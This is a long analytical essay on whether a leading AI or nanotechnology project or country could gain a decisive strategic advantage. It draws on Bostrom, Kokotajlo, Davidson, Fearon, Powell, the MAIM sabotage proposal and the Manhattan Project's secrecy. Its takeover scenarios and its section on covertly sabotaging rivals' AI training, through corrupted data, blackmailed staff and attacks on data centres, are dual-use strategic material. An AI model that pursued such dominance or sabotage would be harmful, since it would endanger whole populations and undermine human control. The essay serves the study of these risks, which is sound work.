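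A rival might shorten the gap by copying the leader. Bostrom thought that even a project that closely monitored the leader would need months to switch to the leader's approach. One of Grace's readers found this puzzling, since a government good enough at spying to steal the leader's program could run it. Another reader suggested that the follower might take time to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the stolen program might not suit its computers. Both delays seem real, but a government already frightened of falling behind could probably keep them short.

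Christiano raised a different objection, about how large a jump in productivity a small group would need. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be worth about ten trillion dollars a year, around a tenth of what the world produces. If it became only a thousand times as productive, its output would be worth less than the world spends on its armed forces. New technologies also usually spread, because a small group that invents something useful earns more by selling or leasing it than by keeping it to itself. In wartime the inventor has a reason to keep it secret, but allies then share technology with each other until only a handful of blocs remain.

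One reader thought this bar was too high, because a project could overpower the world's armies without outproducing the whole economy, or could steal what it needed. Christiano replied that the project was more likely to be the victim of theft, since a government with soldiers would probably confiscate the assets of a company that suddenly became that rich. His objection is convincing for a small company operating openly, but less so for a superpower, which starts with perhaps a quarter of the world's output and has its own army.

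### How long leads have been

The best-known military case fits Bostrom's range. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, even though it had spies inside the American project. In 1997 Gubrud thought the United States was at most a few years ahead of its nearest rivals in industrial technology, and he doubted even that. He also expected a race to build assemblers to be close, because the cost of a breakthrough falls as the surrounding science matures. A country that couldn't afford a crash programme might therefore arrive only a few years after one that could.

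Leads between AI companies can be much shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that anyone could download and run. R1 works in a similar way and did about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), points out that OpenAI's announcement made the method easier to reproduce because it included a graph of how the model's performance rose with the amount of computing it used to answer.

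A short lead is reassuring only while the length of tasks AI can complete takes months to double. At METR's recent pace, a four-month lead is little more than one doubling, which would put the leader ahead by a factor of about two and a half. If the doubling time fell to a month, the same lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 16, and at a week, by a factor of more than 100,000. These are ratios of task lengths, not of economic or military power.

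A single pair of models from 2024 and 2025 can't establish how far rivals trail today, and release dates can hide the true gap. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so for part of 2022 it was further ahead than outsiders could tell. A company whose AI systems were speeding up its own research would have an even stronger reason to keep its best model private. Mathematics test scores may also be a poor guide to whether the follower's model could take over research, the ability that matters most if AI begins to speed up its own development.

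### The dispute over slower transitions

Bostrom's argument is strongest when the takeoff is short compared with the lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a leader could also gain such an advantage in a slower takeoff. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen ten to a hundred times faster, with growth spread across many projects and countries.

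Kokotajlo noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer ones would be limited only by their ammunition. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, moved to 1910, could have defeated every other country combined. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough for world domination in the industrial era, though no country ever had one. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could take over the world even in this slower kind of transition.

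He kept L/T the same and shrank both L and T. The historical step is weaker than it looks, because an army of 1939 fighting in 1910 would soon have needed fuel and spare parts, and the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied nearly enough of them. But even if 30 years is not quite right, some lead would presumably have been long enough.

Kokotajlo still had to explain how a project could keep its lead for several years. Selling its discoveries would reveal them to rivals, so it would have to keep them secret and rely on outside funding. He thought this was feasible, because investors and parent companies had long funded loss-making AI laboratories. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same as before. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but he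 thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. He counted any alliance of other projects against the leader as one more project that might win.

Kokotajlo himself withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader knows a hundred useful things that the follower does not. If the follower learns a hundred things a year, it is a year behind. If research speeds up tenfold for everyone, the follower can learn them in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would then have to keep a thousand things secret.

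Kokotajlo illustrated the mistake with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The formula describes this situation, in which each project relies on its own discoveries. But the leader might get nine tenths of its new ideas from public research, which the follower can read too. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind that pushes both cars forward. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. He now thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

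The table at the start of this section therefore overstates the leader's advantage wherever both sides draw on the same pool of knowledge, because L falls along with T. The advantage depends heavily on how much of the important research a single project does itself and doesn't share. Kokotajlo wrote in his *Review* that if one company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The 30 percent figure is a judgement for which he gave no calculation.

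Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than Kokotajlo had supposed. Christiano found it plausible that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated. He was more doubtful about companies. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight the American government if it could take control of it from inside, through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology, "and maybe some skullduggery". This route depends more on influence within the leading country than on relative military strength.

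The value of a lead depends on surprise as well as speed. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano described how a small company could become dominant through surprise. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became worth more than almost everything else in the economy, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then have 90 percent, because it owns the right chips and employs the right people. This can happen only if others don't expect it. Investors and governments who expected the change would buy chips, hire researchers and start projects beforehand, which would raise the price of those resources and spread them among more owners.

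A fast transition that everyone expected might therefore produce several well-prepared rivals, while a somewhat slower one that most people dismissed might produce a single winner. Christiano thought an abrupt, unforeseen revaluation was not very likely, and that clearer communication could make it even less likely. Companies now spend enormous sums on AI, which suggests that the world is better prepared than it would have been in 2014, though investors could still be wrong about which resource will be scarce.

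### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant even if every country got the technology on the same day. In the Forethought paper, Davidson mainly asks whether the country with the largest economy could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone.

Under ordinary exponential growth it can't. If one economy is twice the size of another and both grow at 3 percent, it will still be twice the size in a century. Davidson thinks advanced AI could change this, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, in the form of chips and robots, and these would produce still more output. The growth rate would rise as the economy grew, so the larger economy would also grow faster. (He acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.) The simplest equation with this property is

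x' = x²

where x is the size of the economy and x' is the rate at which it grows. Its solution, for a starting size of x0, is

x(t) = x0 / (1 − x0 × t)

Let one country start at 2 and the other at 1. At t = 0.4 the larger has reached 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, while the smaller has reached only 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The larger economy was twice the size of the smaller one and is now six times the size. (At t = 0.5 it becomes infinite, because this equation too has no limit on growth.)

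The smaller country reaches size 2 at t = 0.5, so it follows the same curve as the larger one, half a unit of time behind. A head start in size therefore has the same effect as a head start in time. The delay never changes, but the doubling time keeps getting shorter, so more and more doublings fit into that delay.

Trade is the first problem for this argument. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow without the others, they could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. So a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world this way. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would take the United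 States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Even a country with 70 percent of world output would find it painful to stop trading. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, for example, because the necessary machines, materials and skills are spread across many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden break could cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if output were doubling every month by then, the leader would recover in about seven weeks. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms of trade that preserved its lead.

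The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries can copy the leader's discoveries by buying its products and taking them apart. He suggests that the most profitable use of American AI might be to direct German workers in German factories to build better machines, including robots. Much of the new industry would then be in Germany, where each generation of robots would build the next. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid American companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history. Davidson thinks a government might manage that if a small group had seized power, or if a group of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals and extended existing restrictions on AI chip exports.

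A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong replied that copying might become much harder. Once AI systems do all the research in a data centre, no human needs to know the important secrets, and no human spy can get a job there. Other countries could still try to break in electronically, but the leader's more advanced AI would defend against this. The reader thought that with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. This is plausible for research secrets, but less so for products such as robots and phones, which have to leave the country if the leader wants to export them.

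Whether a lead fades or grows therefore depends on which forces are stronger. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models this as a contest between two economic blocs. Without its constant terms, hardware limits and capital, the model reduces to two equations. Let x now be the leader's advantage in AI technology and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI:

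dx/dt = −a × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x − b × z

Copying and competition close the gaps in technology and use at the rates a and b. But wider use gives the leader data and experience that improve its technology (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). Both gaps eventually close if a × b is larger than β × ρ, and both keep widening if it is smaller. For example, if a and b are both 0.3 per year, the follower catches up when β and ρ are both 0.2, but keeps falling further behind when they are both 0.4.

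An intelligence explosion would make *a* negative, so the technology gap would widen by itself. But the example shows that a leader can pull away without one. Sytsma finds the same in the full model, where profits also pay for more hardware. He ran thousands of simulations under widely varying assumptions. In some, an early lead faded, while in others even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance. The model assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human workers completely, and nobody knows the real values of its rates. The results are therefore conditions to watch for rather than a forecast.

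The resource limits that end a military build-up also constrain economic leads. Once the leader has the best technology that physics allows, it stops improving and the others catch up. Davidson sees one way for the leader to avoid this: taking new resources while its lead lasts. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the rest, and keep that share after losing its technological lead. If being first in space let it claim nearly everything, a smaller economic lead would be enough. Davidson deliberately leaves out the military question of whether other countries would let this happen.

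Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion in total. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion worth of machines and had nine months before a competitor matched its AI. If the machines doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion worth. But Davidson estimates that machines would take about a year to double soon after AI reaches human level, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion worth. He later added that faster doubling would be more plausible if the company first went through an intelligence explosion in software. The government would also have to leave the company alone throughout, despite having strong national security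 reasons to step in.

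## Why rivals may race or attack before the lead is complete

Most of the arithmetic so far concerns what a leader could do to its rivals once it was ahead. But governments also act on what they expect. A government that expects a neighbour's arsenal to double every month has a reason to start its own build-up, or to wreck the neighbour's factories, while the two are still equal. If it expects the arsenal to double every twenty years, it can wait. Expecting a fast transition can therefore start a race or a war before anyone has an advantage, even if the technology turns out to be slow.

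### The arms race and the crisis

Cold War strategists judged any military confrontation by whether the arms race was stable and whether a crisis would be. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud thought molecular manufacturing would make both unstable. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain an important advantage by building faster than its rival, and a crisis is unstable if a country can gain one by moving first, for example by mobilising or attacking.

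Suppose two countries with equal industries try to avoid an arms race by promising not to start building weapons, and each would need a month to discover that the other was cheating. By the force-ratio formula, a month's head start would make the cheater 6 percent stronger than its rival if production doubles every year, twice as strong if it doubles every month, and about a thousand times as strong if it doubles every three days. A cautious government could rely on the same promise and inspectors only in the first case.

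Gubrud doubted that any country would get so far ahead, but he argued that the fear of falling behind would be enough to start the race. He also doubted that any country would hold back for long when it could multiply its forces many times over at little cost. People had foreseen the dangers of the nuclear arms race too, but it still went on until thousands of missiles were minutes from their targets.

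He described two ways such a race could turn into a war. A country with poorer technology or fewer resources might begin early and in secret, then feel forced to use its lead before losing it. Or an established superpower might see a newcomer building quickly and attack while it still could. Both would be preventive attacks, made because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

Gubrud argues that the advantage of striking first in a crisis grows as both sides deploy more weapons. Once they have filled the oceans and the space near the Earth with small armed machines, every machine has enemies close by. The distance between neighbours falls as their numbers rise (a thousandfold increase in the same volume of sea cuts it to a tenth), so attacks reach their targets sooner. If one side strikes everywhere at once, the other cannot warn its forces faster than the speed of light, and in practice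 it will need longer. Gubrud also expected masses of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything as large as a missile submarine, which would remove the best protection that nuclear powers have today.

The danger of falling behind begins as soon as somebody has factories that copy themselves. Intermingled fleets become dangerous only after an enormous build-up, and by then countries might have agreed to keep their forces apart. Gubrud expected advanced AI to cause much the same problems without assemblers, because it could run factories and armies that need no people. These problems would probably develop more slowly, since ordinary factories take longer to copy.

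### A deal that both sides want and cannot trust

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should both do better by settling on roughly the terms a war would produce. One reason governments sometimes fight anyway, according to the political scientist James Fearon in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that leaders hide or exaggerate their strength. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance against Russia if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Russia would win and conceded very little. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate without revealing how it planned to fight. A country with a secret breakthrough would have the same difficulty, because its rivals would not make concessions in response to an advantage they didn't know about, and proof of the breakthrough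 might help them copy or destroy it.

Fearon's other answer is that governments may not be able to trust each other to keep a bargain. He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to leave him alone. For two countries, the condition for this kind of breakdown is

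pf − ps > cA + cB

where pf is country A's chance of winning if it strikes first, ps is its chance if it strikes second, and cA and cB are the two countries' costs of war as a share of what they are fighting over. If each side's cost is a tenth, striking first has to be worth more than 20 percentage points. No peaceful division is then safe, because at least one country would always do better by attacking.

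This is a pure case of Gubrud's unstable crisis, but Fearon doubted that such cases had occurred. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet their countries had been living in peace with the same military technology. He thought it more likely that the temptation to strike first makes other disputes harder to settle. This is somewhat reassuring about intermingled fleets, but less than it seems, because the leaders of 1914 at least knew their weapons well.

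Fearon thought preventive attacks were historically more important. The promise that a country can't trust in this case is about the future, as a small model shows. Country A is stronger today, but country B is growing. They have to divide something worth 1 this year and again next year, such as the income from a disputed territory, and whoever wins a war takes all of it from then on. Besides the costs cA and cB, the model has three quantities:

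- p is A's chance of winning a war this year.
- Δ is the amount by which that chance falls by next year.
- δ is the discount factor, the present value of one unit of next year's income.

If A attacks now, it can expect p(1 + δ) − cA. If it waits, B can give it the whole of this year's income, which is worth 1. But next year B could expect 1 − p + Δ − cB from a war of its own, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most p − Δ + cB for A. Waiting is therefore worth no more than 1 + δ(p − Δ + cB), and A attacks if

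δΔ > 1 − p + cA + δcB

With p = 0.8, both costs at 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.39. Dividing by 0.9 gives about 0.43, so A attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than about 43 percentage points, from 80 percent to below 37 percent.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is about to fall to 30 percent. Attacking now is worth 1.42 to A and 0.28 to B. If B handed over all of this year's income and half of next year's, A would get 1.45 and B 0.45, so both would be better off than in a war. But next year B could expect 0.6 from a war, so it would no longer accept half. A knows this today, so it attacks, even though both countries understand the situation perfectly and neither wants a war for its own sake.

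Fearon points out that a state can have a reason to attack a rising rival without believing that the rival will attack it later. It only has to fear the peace terms the rival could demand once it is stronger. A government might therefore try to stop a rival's AI project even if it was sure the rival would never invade.

The general version comes from Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. In Powell's condition, a declining state fights if it can secure more by fighting now than the sum of everything available today and whatever the rising state can credibly leave it later. With M for what each country can secure by fighting and V for the value of everything still to be divided next year, this is

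M_A(now) > 1 + δ[V − M_B(next year)]

Putting in the amounts from the two-year model gives the same inequality as before. Powell's own states go on dividing the income for ever, and war destroys a fraction d of it in place of a fixed cost. If they care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d

When war destroys a tenth of the income, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough, compared with 43 in the two-year model. The threshold is lower because B can offer one year's income, which is a large part of the total over two years but trivial compared with income that never ends.

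The same condition explains why nuclear weapons keep the peace in this model. If war would destroy half or more of what the countries are fighting over, a preventive war would be worthwhile only if Δ were more than 1. No shift in power can be that large, however fast it happens, because a probability cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points.

Powell also showed that the temptation to strike first is a kind of power shift, because a country that holds its fire gives the other side the chance to strike first and so becomes weaker. The arms race and the crisis that Gubrud describes therefore have the same cause. In both, a country that waits even briefly loses much of its power.

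### The same shift at different speeds

If the change takes longer, B has more years in which to pay A for staying peaceful. Suppose again that A's chance of winning falls from 80 to 30 percent, but that the countries divide an income of 1 every year for ever, with δ at 0.9 and war destroying a tenth. Attacking at once is worth 7.2 to A. The most that B can credibly offer depends on how long the shift takes:

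| Time for the shift | B's best credible offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.3 | A attacks |
| Five years | 6.3 | A attacks |
| Ten years | 7.6 | Peace is possible |
| Fifteen years | 8.0 | Peace is possible |

The total loss of power is the same in every row. If it happens over ten years or more, B can make up for it by handing over nearly all the income while B is still weak. If an AI project could overtake everyone within months, it would not have time to hand over anything comparable to what its rivals expected to lose.

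In the five-year row, A's chance falls by just ten points a year, too little to satisfy Powell's condition in any single year, but A can see where the decline will end. Krainin (2015) proved that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war in this way, sometimes after a delay. Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) had earlier proposed that the temptation to start such a war depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, but also on how far behind they expect it to end up and how likely they think a later war is. These expectations may be wrong.

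The model also assumes that winning a war solves the problem permanently. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticised this theory of preventive war for not explaining how fighting removes the problem that caused it. An attack that destroys a rival's laboratory but leaves its scientists alive may delay the rival by only a few years, after which the attacker faces the same decision with an angrier opponent.

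### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It was in much the same position as country A, because it knew that its main rival would eventually catch up, but it didn't attack.

Part of the reason is that the American nuclear advantage was smaller than it sounds. Scott Gartner's table of historical statistics, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 6 bombs in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Weapons and Warfare's *The US Strategy for Nuclear War* (2017) gives only 13 for 1947 and 50 for 1948. The government did not release its own figures for those years until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The 1947 war plan, according to Weapons and Warfare, covered seventy Soviet cities, with eight bombs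 for Moscow and seven for Leningrad, and needed 133 bombs within a month. Even by Gartner's higher count, the country had less than a quarter of that number. A May 1949 plan called for 150 bombs, and by Gartner's count the stockpile first exceeded that number in 1949, the year the American monopoly ended.

Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry atomic bombs to their targets. According to a military-history wiki on Fandom, the original programme produced 65 of these aircraft, and the air force received the last one in 1947. In the spring of that year, none of the bombs in the stockpile was fully assembled.

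Very few people knew any of this. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written most of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reports the speech. Most politicians who might have argued for or against a preventive war therefore could not judge p.

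Some Americans argued for striking first. According to the military historian Gian Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy that seemed about to launch an air attack became widespread after 1945 and influenced American planning. Leaders often spoke about it cryptically because many Americans believed strongly that their country should never strike first. They discussed it more openly after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Time's *Background For War* reported in 1950 that Navy Secretary Francis Matthews wanted the United States to consider starting a war for the sake of peace, and that the air force had suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for a similar proposal. President Truman stopped official discussion of the subject.

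This fits the theory fairly well. With so few bombs, the United States could not be sure of winning, and the losses could have been terrible, since the Soviet army was in central Europe and might have marched west while Soviet cities burned. American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. And even a successful bombing campaign would not have kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb later unless somebody occupied or inspected the country. The United States did seek inspections by agreement, through the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. But a moral objection to attacking first would also have kept the United States from attacking, and we can't tell from one case which reason mattered most.

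The temptation to wage preventive war did not disappear in 1949. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying permanently ready to deter the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but he feared that paying for it indefinitely might be worse than fighting. That is a separate reason for preventive war, and it does not require a shift in power.

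The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that being first with a terrible weapon does not automatically bring dominance, but it is much weaker evidence about faster technologies, because several of the reasons for restraint depended on slow production. On Gartner's figures, the stockpile doubled about every nine months. At the 15-hour doubling time of Phoenix's nanofactory, going from 6 bombs to 235 would take a little over three days (if the factory could make such things at all), and the shortage that made victory doubtful would hardly have existed. Truman could also put off the decision for four years without obvious harm, which a government with a lead of a few weeks could not do. Its leaders might still be unwilling to start a war, because their consciences and their fear of retaliation don't depend on how fast factories work.

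Gubrud drew his own warning from the years after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. Through the 1950s, the United States stayed ready to strike first if a major war seemed inevitable, even after the Soviet Union could clearly hit back. Long-range missiles then cut the warning time to minutes, so each side had to fear losing its bombers and missiles on the ground. Gubrud thought the danger peaked in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, thirteen years after the monopoly ended, when a few more accidents or bad decisions could have led to nuclear war.

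### Deterrence by sabotage

Between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union fell further behind the United States in nuclear weapons every year. It raced to build its own bomb because it had no realistic way to stop the American programme by force. A country that is behind in AI today might also be able to attack its rival's data centres, which are large, fragile and connected to networks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this situation and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds a superintelligence.

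In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that the same fear could keep the peace. In their view, a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether the rival kept control of it or not, so they expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival dominance. They also expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from attempting such projects. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age.

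Their ladder of possible attacks starts with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or blackmailed employees corrupt the training data or the model so that the finished system performs badly. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

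Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that nobody can reliably defend against all this. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long, could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. They conclude that the leading AI powers are already in the position MAIM describes and only need to recognise it.

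The two-year model suggests why sabotage is more likely than war, and why the arrangement may be less calm than its inventors hope. If each side loses only 0.01 from an attack, compared with 0.1 from war, a fall of about 24 percentage points in A's chances is enough to justify attacking, down from 43. Sabotage does less damage than war, but states will have reason to use it more often. It also rarely settles anything permanently. Spoiling a training run might delay a rival by a few months, and the saboteur would then have to find a way in again.

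For the threat to deter anyone, governments also need to know what would lead a rival to carry it out. There may be no moment as clear as a missile launch when an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose steeply during 2026, and it is hard to say at which percentage a foreign government should have treated the project as a threat. A state that sets the limit too low will attack ordinary commercial projects, and one that sets it too high may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that states must tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones. They suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, possibly by AI systems that could examine a rival's code and report only whether the rival was keeping to the agreed limits. They admit that this idea is speculative. It also requires rivals to agree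 on the limits beforehand, which is much of what a treaty would have to do.

Dispersed targets would also weaken the threat. MAIM works best if a dangerous project needs one enormous data centre visible to satellites. A country could instead train its system across many smaller sites, or hide copies of a finished model. If most of the progress came from better software running on existing chips, as in the software feedback loop, there might be no suspicious construction to watch, and the important discoveries would survive the loss of any one building. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect inspections to help if AI development one day needs fewer chips or becomes less centralised, but a rapid change would remove the easy targets before inspectors were in place.

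The gravest risk is escalation. A missile attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, and the victim might not accept that the attacker meant to go no further. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want states to build up their means of cyberattack so that they don't need missiles, to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, and to put large data centres far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but the first two conflict. Their paper recommends covert cyberattacks partly because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so the saboteur can stay hidden. But a victim that blames an ordinary software fault will fix it and carry on undeterred, while one that suspects sabotage whenever a run fails may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

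A faster transition makes each of these problems worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare their proposal to the nuclear stalemate, but the superpowers had decades to learn what would provoke each other and still came close to war in 1962. In a takeoff lasting several years, rivals might have time for inspections, warnings and minor sabotage before anyone considered a missile strike. If it lasted weeks, a government that discovered a rival's project late might have to choose almost immediately between a large attack and none.

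## Whether governments would see it coming

A government's time to respond depends on when it learns of a technology, as well as on how fast the technology grows. Phoenix's minimum estimate for getting from the first working fabricator to a full-sized nanofactory was 40 days. If everyone can see the fabricator coming five years beforehand, legislators have five years and 40 days to respond. If a transition takes three years but its owner hides it for the first 30 months, they have only six months, even though three years is about 27 times as long as 40 days.

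Speed and surprise can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Expected | Not expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | The year-2000 computer fault | The attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 |
| **Slow** | An ageing population | The American atomic bomb project, for most of Congress |

The speed of a change does not by itself determine whether a government sees it coming. Many computers stored years as two digits and would have misread the date the moment 2000 began, but programmers knew exactly when this would happen, and governments and companies spent years repairing them. The attack on Pearl Harbor lasted about two hours, and the American forces there were not ready for it. A country can estimate decades ahead how many pensioners it will have, because most of them are already paying taxes. The atomic bomb project ran for three years, long enough for Congress to debate it, but most members did not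 know what they were funding.

### The driver and the headlights

In *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, Treder (2005) compared developing nanotechnology to driving at night toward an unseen chasm, too fast to stop within the distance the headlights show. He proposed switching to high beams, by which he meant doing more research. High beams reach almost three times as far, which gives a driver at the same speed almost three times as long to react, so looking further ahead can partly replace slowing down. His organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, had outlined thirty studies on the basic science, the route from a first machine to a factory, and possible policies. He also considered slowing down, but several countries were competing to develop the technology, and a country that slowed could not count on the others to do the same.

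Treder expected that some development programmes might be secret. Designs prepared in advance would make secrecy easier, because a team could work for years on computers and do only the last few weeks of work where a satellite might notice it. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud lists "virtual" arsenals among the dangers, alongside secret and untested ones. Inspectors can't count these weapons as they count missiles, because the weapons exist only as data files until a factory makes them.

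Published designs could give governments more warning. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that if many engineers had access to a feasible design, they would develop an assembler sooner, partly because they could work out which abilities they still lacked. A government could use the same analysis to decide what to watch for. Designs prepared in advance are therefore most dangerous when only one team has them.

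The main argument that governments would see the technology coming is that the work would be too big to hide. Gubrud thought a serious project would cost billions of dollars and could occupy as many teams of designers and experimenters as anyone could assemble. He expected a race to start only when success seemed about five years of work away. Until then, sceptics would keep budgets small unless a frightening threat appeared, and researchers would have to justify their work by selling useful products. Nanotechnology would then develop as an ordinary industry in several countries, where their governments could watch it.

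Even an attempt to hide such research can reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

Five years would be enough for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law. But governments have the most reason to stop sharing information at the start of a race, so they may know less about each other just when that knowledge starts to matter. In the Foresight Institute scenario in which Japan builds the first assembler, every major power soon has public and secret military programmes. Their strategists understand the danger. They find many ways for a country with better technology to strike first, and the defences they find are possible in principle but would not be ready in time. Nobody is surprised that the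 technology exists, but no country knows how far the others have got.

Treder's own forecasts show another difficulty with warnings. He wrote in 2005 that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, probably would by 2015 and "almost certainly will by 2020". His colleague Phoenix had been a little more cautious. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports that he had very little doubt it would come within three decades and thought it possible within ten years. By its fifth anniversary, the Center had pushed its dates back by about five years. *CRN at Five Years Old*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes as encouraging that mainstream scientists were moving their estimates closer.

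Nobody had built a nanofactory by 2026, so a government that believed Treder in 2005 would have spent over twenty years preparing for something that had not arrived. Better warning would have changed nothing so far, and officials who remember a false alarm may ignore the next one. Gubrud's approach seems safer because governments would watch for a condition, that success is within about five years' effort, without committing to a date.

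### The atomic bomb and the people who paid for it

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, was the kind of huge industrial effort that ought to be visible. The government seized land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and built a production site that housed about 75,000 workers, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts. Anyone driving past could see the site, but very few people knew what it was for. Leaders of the House and Senate put the project's funding into larger spending bills and told other members that it was for war work they should not question. Congress approved $800 million this way in 1944. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, which interviews a New York Times reporter who investigated the episode, puts the number of legislators who knew at eight.

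Some of the others noticed that something was missing. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) described a meeting with Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the military spending subcommittee and was unhappy that the War Department had refused to give him any details. Patterson brought General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. He told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate a letter about the matter to a stenographer.

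As a senator, Harry Truman also asked questions about the unexplained spending, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his investigation. President Roosevelt told him nothing even after Truman became vice-president in January 1945. Truman learned about the bomb only when Roosevelt died on 12 April and he became president. Less than four months later, the United States dropped it on Hiroshima.

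The secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union. According to a page of the project's internal history written in 1944, investigators had kept spies from getting any substantial information. Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, was passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. The historian William Burr (2009) writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two in building their own bomb.

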